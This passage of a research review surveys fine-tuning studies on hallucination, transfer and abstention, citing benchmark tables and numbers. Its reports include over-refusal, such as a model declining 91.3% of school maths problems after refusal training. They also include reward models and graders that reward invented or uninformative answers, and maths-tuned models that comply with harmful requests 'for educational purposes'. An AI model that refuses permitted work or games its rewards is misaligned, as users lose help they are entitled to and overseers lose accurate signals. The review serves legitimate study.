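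In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post about the paper's first version, Goedecke objected that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to reason. He also thought the task was unsuitable because applying a fixed list of operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and abandoning bad ones. He pointed out that people also reason badly outside their own fields.

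In a later version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues addressed the complaint about size by tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on the same kind of strings. Both models scored 100% on combinations they were trained on, but on new combinations of familiar operations, Llama scored only 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. Neither model could solve a one-step problem after training on two-step problems.

Goedecke's objection to the task still applies, and I think the training was also unusually narrow. The large models trained for 24,000 steps on batches of 128 strings, about three million in all, and the problems hardly varied in what they asked for. Training only on two-step problems doesn't require a model to learn to count the steps. The experiment shows that narrow tuning produces narrow skills, but varied tuning may carry over better, as it did for the linear functions of Goddard and colleagues.

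### Instructions that a model learns to ignore

The best-known claim about transfer is the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in the training prompts, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompts.

Suppose the hand is a jack, 7, 4 and 3. If the jack counts as 10, the cards add up to 24. If it counts as 11, they add up to 25, and the player needs a different expression, such as 3 × (11 − 7 + 4). A model that still answers 10 + 7 + 4 + 3 when the jack counts as 11 is hallucinating in Chakraborty and colleagues' sense, because the answer looks normal but breaks a rule in the prompt.

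The other task was finding a route through city streets. The model gave compass directions in training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules, with routes scored per step.

| Task | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
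| Routes, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Routes, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on rules the model had never trained on, though only by about three points in the card game, while SFT greatly reduced it. But the two methods differed in more than their training signals. Chu and colleagues gave the model some SFT before reinforcement learning to stabilise the format of its answers. During reinforcement learning, the model could also revise its answers after feedback from a checking program, and allowing more revisions improved generalisation.

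In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and traced it to the training prompts. These always gave the same value for a jack, so a model could get every answer right without reading the line that stated it. The researchers tested this explanation with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After training models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", they changed the prompt to ask for numbers, but kept a scoring program that accepted only the old words. The models scored about as well as they had on the original puzzle, which showed that they could still solve it but were answering in the old words despite the new instruction.

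The researchers remedied this by varying the instructions. In each training example, they replaced the four action names with random words defined in the prompt. They also trained on several values for the face cards. Success under unseen instructions rose markedly, and performance on the original tasks changed little. A family that tunes a chatbot on its card game could likewise include hands scored under several versions of the rules. Otherwise the chatbot may keep using the old scoring after the family changes a rule.

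Varied prompts alone didn't prepare the models for harder puzzles, such as larger boards with two boxes. The training answers also had to include reasoning. With both, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these two tasks. But SFT caught up partly by imitating reinforcement learning, because the reasoning came from a copy of Qwen3-8B trained that way on each task, and Lin and colleagues kept only its correct solutions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks to the data to explain the gap in vision-language models, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow it.

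### Worked solutions and longer training

Some reports of poor transfer may come from stopping training too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics, only slightly better at science and programming, and worse at following instructions. With more training, performance on many of the untrained tasks dipped, recovered and then rose above its starting level. The table gives Qwen3-14B's scores after eight passes through different training sets.

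| Training data | Competition maths | Programming | Science | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 54.7% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 72.8% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 70.9% |
| Long reasoning about a number game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 72.3% |
| Lower-quality maths solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 62.7% |

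Training a model to reason about a simple number game also improved its performance in science and programming, which the training data didn't mention. Ren and colleagues attribute this to habits such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end. These habits are useful in many subjects, so learning them does more than fill a gap in the training data.

The improvement on HaluEval is weaker evidence about hallucination than it looks. In HaluEval, a model judges whether a piece of text contains a hallucination, so the benchmark tests detection. Scores rose with every training set, including the one that nearly halved the programming score. They also did not track reasoning ability. With the number of training steps fixed, one pass over the full dataset gave 75.2% on HaluEval and eight passes over an eighth of it gave 72.6%, although the repeated passes gave better results on every reasoning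 test. A likely explanation is that base models often answer such questions in the wrong form, which almost any SFT corrects. The study also used TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but its main results report how helpful the answers were, not how truthful.

Long training on worked solutions helped, whereas in the experiments on unknown facts, PaLM 2-S did best when training stopped early. This difference makes sense if a capable model can learn to produce the steps of a solution for itself but can only memorise a fact such as someone's birthplace. Even with worked solutions, though, sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate reduced performance broadly, including in mathematics.

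After training only on mathematics, the models also complied with more harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". Compliance increased much less when they were trained on the same solutions without the reasoning, so training on the reasoning seems to have caused most of the harm as well as most of the benefit.

### From one kind of hallucination to another

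More direct evidence comes from studies that tuned a model to reduce one kind of hallucination and then tested it for others. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) used an artificial task that a program could check. The model received a list of random names and had to copy out, for example, the first five that began with E. Any name not on the list counted as a hallucination. Orca and Vicuna, each with 13 billion weights, invented names in more than 80% of their answers.

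The researchers trained models on this exercise either by updating all the weights or by tuning only a string of vectors attached to the system message, the standing instruction that comes before a user's prompt. They tried each method with and without reference data, a set of ordinary reading questions on which the model had to keep its original output. They then tested the models on answering web searches from retrieved pages, summarising meetings and writing clinical reports from conversations. GPT-4 judged whether each output contained anything the source didn't support.

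| Average share of outputs with a hallucination | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| Whole model, names only | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| Whole model, names and reference data | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| System message, names only | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| System message, names and reference data | 18.3% | 33.4% |

Changing all the weights worked better than tuning the system message on the names exercise but worse on the real tasks. On Orca, it increased hallucination with or without the reference data. Tuning the system message with reference data reduced the average hallucination rate for both models, so practice at copying names can help with clinical reports. However, more than four fifths of Orca's improvement came from the clinical reports, where the rate fell from 47.0% to 28.6%, and Vicuna got slightly worse at summarising meetings.

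Orca's clinical reports contained 19% fewer medical terms that were absent from the conversation but only 1.4% fewer that were present, so the improvement didn't come just from leaving things out. By contrast, tuning all of Vicuna's weights on names alone removed 99% of the terms that matched the conversation, leaving its reports with almost no relevant content.

*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found more consistent transfer in vision-language models. The researchers studied questions that hide one false detail among true ones, such as whether a picture shows a cat and a pillar when it shows a cat and a door frame. As the questions became more detailed, the accuracy of InternVL-3.5-14B fell from about 80% to about 20% on one set of images. The researchers used DPO to train models to prefer an answer that corrected the false detail over one that accepted it. The training and test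 images came from different collections.

They also trained a separate copy of the 8-billion-parameter InternVL-3.5 on each of four types of question. The first three types concerned objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The fourth used "what" questions that described an object wrongly. A model scored only if it correctly answered both the false version of a question and the true version.

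| Training questions | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 71.9% | 49.8% | 25.5% |
| Objects | 78.8% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 28.7% |
| Attributes | 71.3% | 76.7% | 56.8% | 26.5% |
| Relations | 69.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% | 24.1% |
| "What" questions | 75.9% | 75.3% | 55.0% | 46.5% |

On average, a copy gained 11.8 points on the type of question it trained on and 1.9 points on the others. Scores on untrained types improved in nine of the twelve comparisons. So the training taught something general about rejecting false details, but the average gain was about six times as large on the trained type.

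Models trained on all four types also did better on outside tests. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL improved on all eight other hallucination benchmarks. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, which requires written answers, fell from 19% to 14%. Average scores on six tests of general ability rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points across the four models in the study, so the models hadn't simply become more inclined to say no. An older method, RLAIF-V, greatly improved another model's written answers to misleading questions but slightly reduced its accuracy on several yes/no tests.

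Text-only models can also learn to question a false premise. In *From Misleading Queries to Accurate Answers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 4,000 questions with background passages and made a misleading version of each. One asks in which "England football game" Malcolm Smith was named most valuable player, although the passage says it was the Super Bowl. They trained models to detect misleading questions, then correct them, then answer the corrected versions.

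The three-stage method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy at detecting hallucinations in summaries from 50.0% to 62.7%, although the training data included no summaries. Ordinary SFT on the same data reached 53.8%. On CQA, a commonsense question test, the three-stage method raised accuracy from 70.8% to 76.4%, while SFT lowered it slightly. The CQA result is better evidence that the model's own answers improved, because detecting hallucinations in summaries closely resembles the first stage of training, which is also a detection task.

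Fine-tuning a model to detect hallucinations doesn't always help it detect them in other datasets, either. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built HaluCheck by inserting errors into Chinese and English texts and records of AI agents at work. One altered passage says that Samsung televisions run webOS, which is LG's system. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 5,000 pairs of correct and altered examples. Both became better at finding errors in new HaluCheck examples. On other datasets, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. Qiu and colleagues suspect the reason is that their inserted errors differed from the errors in those datasets. Language alone probably doesn't explain the result, because HaluCheck also has many English examples. The experiment tested whether the models could find hallucinations in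 finished text, so it doesn't establish whether they would produce fewer of their own.

### Features that go with transfer

Most of the improvements that carried over involved checking something against information given to the model, such as a list, a conversation, a picture or a rule. Many tasks require this skill. None of these experiments is evidence that the same training would help when a model is asked for a birthday it doesn't know.

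Training data also need to include cases that call for the opposite response. When Xiao and colleagues used SFT to train InternVL only on questions with false details, its accuracy on a simple test of which objects a picture contains fell from 91.5% to 69.1%, probably because the right answer in training had always begun with "No" and the model learned to repeat it. When the training data also included questions whose details were true, accuracy was 92.2%.

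Reference data can prevent a subtler version of this problem. In the names exercise, the correct answer was always on one line, so a model could learn to associate line breaks with hallucination. It might then stop a real answer after "The items are:" instead of starting a list. Jones and colleagues found that their tuned models used fewer line breaks and that adding reference data restored most of them. Self-distillation protected known facts in a similar way.

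No training method is best on every task. Even with both true and false questions, SFT cut InternVL's score on questions about objects from 74.2% to 37.5%, while DPO raised it to 76.5%. But DPO did far worse than SFT at filling gaps in code. The type of target can matter as much as the method. In Li and colleagues' work, learning to detect misleading questions, before any training on answers, accounted for about four fifths of Llama 3 8B's gain on summaries and half of its gain on CQA.

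In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) multiplied each token's SFT loss by the probability the model already gives that token. They report better generalisation in mathematics, programming and multimodal tasks. Ordinary SFT pushes hardest on answers the model doesn't know, because the push on a token with probability $p$ has strength $1-p$. One of 365 equally likely birthdays gets about 20 times the push of a known answer with a probability of 0.95. If the multiplier acts as a fixed weight, the strength becomes $p(1-p)$, and the birthday gets about a seventeenth of the push of the known answer. The method should therefore change the model less when the training data contain unknown facts, but it should also be poor at teaching them.

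The model limits what any of these choices can achieve. When Ren and colleagues gave the same worked solutions to weaker models, the models improved only slightly or got worse, even in mathematics. They wrote longer answers but reasoned no better, so they had copied the form of the solutions without learning the method.

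## Can fine-tuning teach a model to say it does not know?

No one can train a model on every fact, such as every person's birthday, and adding facts by fine-tuning can make the model less accurate on those it already knows. The alternative is to train the model to decline questions it can't answer correctly. This is useful only if the model still answers the questions it would get right.

### Copying the answers to unfamiliar examples

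Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a simple account of how a fine-tuned model responds to a question beyond its knowledge. On familiar training examples, the model can reduce its loss by using what it learned in pre-training. On unfamiliar ones it has nothing to draw on, but it can still reduce the loss by learning what sort of answer such examples usually have. Kang and colleagues call the best single response to all of them a "blind guess". It is the distribution of answers $g$ that has the lowest total loss over the set $U$ of unfamiliar training examples:

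$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{i \in U} \ell(g, s_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward function for question $i$. The blind guess is the same for every question. In supervised fine-tuning, it is the overall mix of target answers. If the unfamiliar examples are questions about birthdays paired with the true dates, the blind guess is a spread of dates, but if they are all paired with "I don't know", it is "I don't know". Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar enough.

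Researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. In one training set, the target answers were half B and half C for unfamiliar questions, and spread evenly over the four letters for familiar ones. The tuned model favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, its probabilities drifted towards 50% B and 50% C, whatever the right answer was. When the targets for unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly, the probabilities drifted towards 25% for each letter.

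The other test used trivia questions from TriviaQA. The researchers measured how unfamiliar a question was by sampling 12 answers from the pre-trained model and counting the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, and it declined more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third, a control, was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and how often it declined did not depend on how familiar a question was.

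In Wee and Baghdadi's experiment, the two training sets differed in both the number of abstentions and the facts they contained. With the control copy, the number of abstentions was the same, so the difference in results must come from which questions carried the label. The result also bears on the claim in *Incentives or Ontology?* that a model can only learn which kinds of question to decline. Trivia questions cover many unrelated topics, and the model still declined more of the ones it was likely to miss. It may have relied on a cue as crude as how rare a name looked, but such a cue is still useful if it predicts the model's errors.

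Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the score for abstaining. A random guess on a four-option question earns $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points on average, which is better than abstaining if abstaining scores −3 and worse if it scores 0. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed in the first case and abstained in the second.

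### Reward models with gaps of their own

Relabelling a biography is harder than relabelling a trivia answer, because someone would have to write a version that leaves out only the details the model doesn't know. Reinforcement learning avoids this, since the reward can be calculated from the number of true and false statements. FActScore, a program that splits a text into claims and checks each against a reference source, can count them, but it is too slow and expensive to run throughout training. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict FActScore's results, with 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one.

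But a reward model is also a fine-tuned language model, so it makes blind guesses too. In tests on short answers, reward models that had seen only correct answers to unfamiliar questions rated any unfamiliar answer as correct. This mistake is dangerous in training because it rewards the language model for making things up.

The remedy was to train the reward model on text sampled from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built on. If the reward model knows nothing about a person, the model that generated the sample didn't either, so the sample is mostly false and gets a low score. The reward model therefore learns to give unfamiliar material low scores. The comparison was a standard reward model trained on text from GPT-3.5, which could contain true statements that Llama had no way to judge.

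| Average share of facts that were true | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, pessimistic reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the pessimistic rewards produced at least as many true facts as the SFT model, and far fewer false ones. Asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog called Sam who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The other model called it a series of short films featuring puppets. This answer is vaguer but much closer to the truth, and a user would probably prefer it to a refusal.

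### Removing unknown claims from training answers

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, went back to SFT and rewrote the target answers so that they contained only what the base model already knew. They call this knowledge-aligned SFT, and they compared several ways of doing it. FLAME, a method from 2024, replaces the target answers to factual questions with the base model's own output, on the assumption that a model's output stays within its knowledge. UNIT deletes claims that the base model considers improbable. The researchers' own main method, Recall Rewrite, tests each claim:

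1. A stronger model, gpt-5-mini, splits the target answer into claims and sets aside those that need no particular knowledge, such as opinions.
2. For each remaining claim, gpt-5-mini writes five differently worded questions.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. gpt-5-mini compares these answers with the claim. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one.
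5. gpt-5-mini rewrites the target answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

The team applied this to 3,468 opening exchanges from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed the test. The team then tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the results, asked each tuned model for biographies of 500 people, and checked the claims in them against Wikipedia.

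| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

The last column makes Recall Rewrite look far better than it is. FActScore averages the share of supported claims in each biography over all 500 people, but it counts a refusal as 100% supported, so a model that refused every request would score 100. The 252 refusals contribute 50.4 of the 76.4 points. In the 248 biographies that the model did write, only about 52% of claims were supported on average.

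The other columns still show a real improvement. They imply that unsupported claims fell by 78%, from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell by 49%. Refusing at random would have cut both by the same proportion. The biographies the model did write had roughly 10 supported claims each on average, about as many as before, but 8 unsupported ones instead of 18. Some of this improvement probably comes from the model writing only about better-known people. Becker and colleagues report that almost all the refusals concerned people the model trained on the original answers had hallucinated about.

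FLAME didn't help. The base model's own output contains invented claims, and FLAME trains the model to repeat them. Filtering such output to remove claims that Wikipedia didn't support raised the share of supported claims to 42.3%.

The study's most informative experiment varied only the claims in the training answers. Every version of the training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 full answers and 302 refusals. The tuned model declined 214 of the 500 biographies when all the knowledge-dependent claims in the full answers were known to the base model, 13 when half were unknown, and 4 when all were unknown. So the 302 refusals had almost no effect when at least half of those claims were unknown to the base model.

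Schulman and Goldberg predicted this, and interference between similar facts doesn't easily explain it, because the model's willingness to answer changed rather than its memory. The evidence comes from a single small model, though, and the researchers couldn't hold everything constant. The answers with only known claims averaged 16.5 claims, compared with 12.6 for those with only unknown claims.

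Like filtering SFT data, training after SFT can make a model more cautious. OLMo 3 7B, which has published copies from each stage of its training, refused 9 of the 500 biographies after SFT, 200 after preference optimisation and 229 after reinforcement learning. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 51.8%, and their number rose slightly, from 4,638 to 4,860. Recall Rewrite on the same base model reached 47.3%, with 3,730 supported claims. But it did better than the finished OLMo on a second test about 500 varied people, places and things, with 82.7% of claims supported compared with 78.5%.

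### Rewards that discourage abstention

Reinforcement learning can also make a model less likely to abstain. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned nothing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, none of the four models declined more than 16% of the questions on any of three such tests.

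To fix this, Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these, often by deleting a condition. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7. If the problem doesn't say that the list starts at 1, the erased number could also be 21 or 37. On this version, a model given ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After the mixed training, it worked through the possibilities and said it didn't know.

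With the mixed training, three of the four models declined to answer 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, declined only 4% and needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems to learn to decline. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by up to 5 percentage points on primary-school mathematics and by 3 to 10 points on a set of competition problems. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 55% to 45%.

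The same three models also declined 70% to 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although they had trained only on mathematics. This result is limited because nobody can answer those questions, whereas a birthday has an answer that the model doesn't know. The reward still gave nothing for "I don't know" on a solvable problem that was too hard for the model, so guessing was the best policy on such problems. Shi and colleagues also didn't test the models on factual questions that do have answers, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%.

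### Rewards that distinguish abstention from error

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, covered the case of the unknown birthday with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Their training algorithm samples a group of responses to the same question and compares the reward $r_i$ of each with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

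Training makes a response more probable if its $\hat{A}_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. Their rewards are 0 and −1, so $\hat{A}$ is 1 for the abstention and −1 for the wrong answer. If the group instead contains one abstention and one correct answer, $\hat{A}$ is −1 for the abstention. In larger groups, abstaining becomes more probable whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. No one has to label in advance which questions the model should decline, because its own attempts determine this. If abstentions and wrong answers both received a reward of −1, a group containing only these responses would not teach the model to prefer either.

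Wei and colleagues trained on one set of factual questions and tested on that set and three others. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without a search tool.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong ÷ questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 75% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
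| Reinforcement learning, no credit for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

TruthRL removed more than 60% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. R-Tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels, also reduced the share of wrong answers, but the answers the model still gave were wrong as often as before, as they would be if it had refused at random. On Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning was more selective. The error rate among answered questions fell from 73% to 54%, but the model lost more than half of its correct answers.

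This seems to contradict the TriviaQA experiment, in which "I don't know" labels made a model decline the right questions. A likely reason is the threshold that Wei and colleagues chose. They applied the label only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. If even one was right, the training set kept the correct answer, so it still contained many answers that the model hardly knew. TruthRL in effect sets the threshold at a 50% chance of being right. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a better threshold rather than from reinforcement learning, and SFT with a less extreme threshold might narrow the gap.

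Fixed labels also go out of date, because they are made before training and the model's knowledge changes during it. Wei and colleagues suggest this is why adding such labels to TruthRL didn't improve it.

The benefit was larger when the model could read retrieved documents. On average, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and right ones rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. The paper's 2026 published version also cites two newer methods that train models to express or reason about their uncertainty. A model that does this well could give a doubtful answer and mark it as doubtful, rather than having to assert it or withhold it.

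### Tasks outside a model's remit

Developers may also want a model to recognise a task it wasn't built for. In *Driving with LLMs*, Chen, Sinavski and colleagues (2023) adapted LLaMA-7B to control a simulated car and answer questions about the traffic around it. Chakraborty and colleagues say the developers added out-of-scope questions that the model should learn to refuse, but the original paper describes something subtler. GPT-3.5 wrote 16 training questions and answers for each of 10,000 traffic situations, under instructions that covered two kinds of awkward question.

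When a question was about driving but couldn't be answered from the car's observations, the developers taught the model to say it couldn't answer. When a question had nothing to do with driving, such as one about tourist sights in London, they taught it to warn that the question was outside its scope and then answer anyway, because they wanted to keep its general abilities. The same approach would suit a chatbot fine-tuned on a family's card game. Its training data could include hands that the stated rules don't cover, each paired with a reply that says so.

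Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether these examples reduced hallucination, but their evaluation shows that automatic grading can reward uninformative caution. When they submitted "I don't know" as the answer to every question, GPT-3.5 gave an average score of 2.92 on a scale from 0 to 10, while human graders gave 0.

Training a model to refuse some questions can also make it refuse tasks that it does well. After R-Tuning on factual questions, a model declined 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. A model trained with TruthRL on the same factual questions declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right. The problem was milder with Recall Rewrite, after which the tuned model refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions. Most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing, which hardly depends on knowing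 facts.

### How many right answers a refusal is worth

Over-refusal is hard to measure because a given model may be unable to answer an answerable question. In one part of UnknownBench, half of the questions contain invented concepts and should be declined. Recall Rewrite raised the share of these questions that the model declined from 51% to 79%. The published precision and recall imply that the share of ordinary questions it declined also rose, from about 24% to 47%. Some of these refusals were correct, because a model with 4 billion weights doesn't know the answers to many ordinary questions.

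A fairer test compares the right answers that a method loses with the wrong ones it prevents. If a wrong answer does $L$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, more abstention is worthwhile when

$$L > \frac{\text{right answers lost}}{\text{wrong answers avoided}}$$

Recall Rewrite lost about 2,500 supported claims and avoided about 7,000 unsupported ones, so it is worthwhile if the harm of a false claim is more than 0.36 times the benefit of a true one. On Llama, the threshold is 0.62 for R-Tuning and 0.03 for TruthRL. TruthRL is therefore better than the untuned model for almost anyone who minds being misled, while R-Tuning is better only for people who consider errors fairly harmful.

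Developers can also choose how cautious the model becomes by changing the reward for abstaining. When Wei and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.5, answering became worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being right. On one question set, wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8% and right ones from 56.6% to 50.5%, so the model lost 1.7 right answers for each wrong one it avoided. That could be acceptable for questions about drug doses but not for pub quizzes, and a general-purpose chatbot has to handle both with the same weights.

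### Frontier models on AA-Omniscience

The leading models are far larger than any of these, and AA-Omniscience gives a view of how they handle the same choice. The test tells each model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The model has no search tool. Besides accuracy and hallucination rate, Jackson and colleagues report a net score:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

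A model that declined every question would score 0. That score would have ranked fourth of 36 when the benchmark launched in November 2025, because only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The best score was 4.8. On the revised question set of October 2026, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 67.

Fable 5.2 was right on 79% of questions, and combining this with its net score shows that it must have been wrong on about 12%. About one in eight of the answers it gave were therefore false. Its hallucination rate is higher, at roughly 57%, because the denominator is only the 21% of questions that it didn't get right.

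The denominator matters even more when comparing models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher hallucination rate than Claude Fable 5, at 72.6% compared with 63.6%. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which includes those it declined to answer, gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
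|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Revised | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate rose by nine percentage points, but its wrong answers rose by less than two. It attempted more questions and gained as many right answers as wrong ones, so its net score didn't change. The rate rose so steeply partly because the model answered more questions correctly, and the denominator excludes correct answers. Fable 5.2 then did much better, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions, which lowered most models' scores.

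Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4% means it gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions, which is excellent if it also answered many correctly. But a model can also get a low rate by rarely answering. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Developers don't publish enough about how they train their models to show whether abstention training in particular produced these results. Greater knowledge explains at least part of the progress. When Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, Artificial Analysis attributed its lead mainly to higher accuracy, and noted that accuracy rises strongly with size among open models. Even Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains when it lacks the right one.
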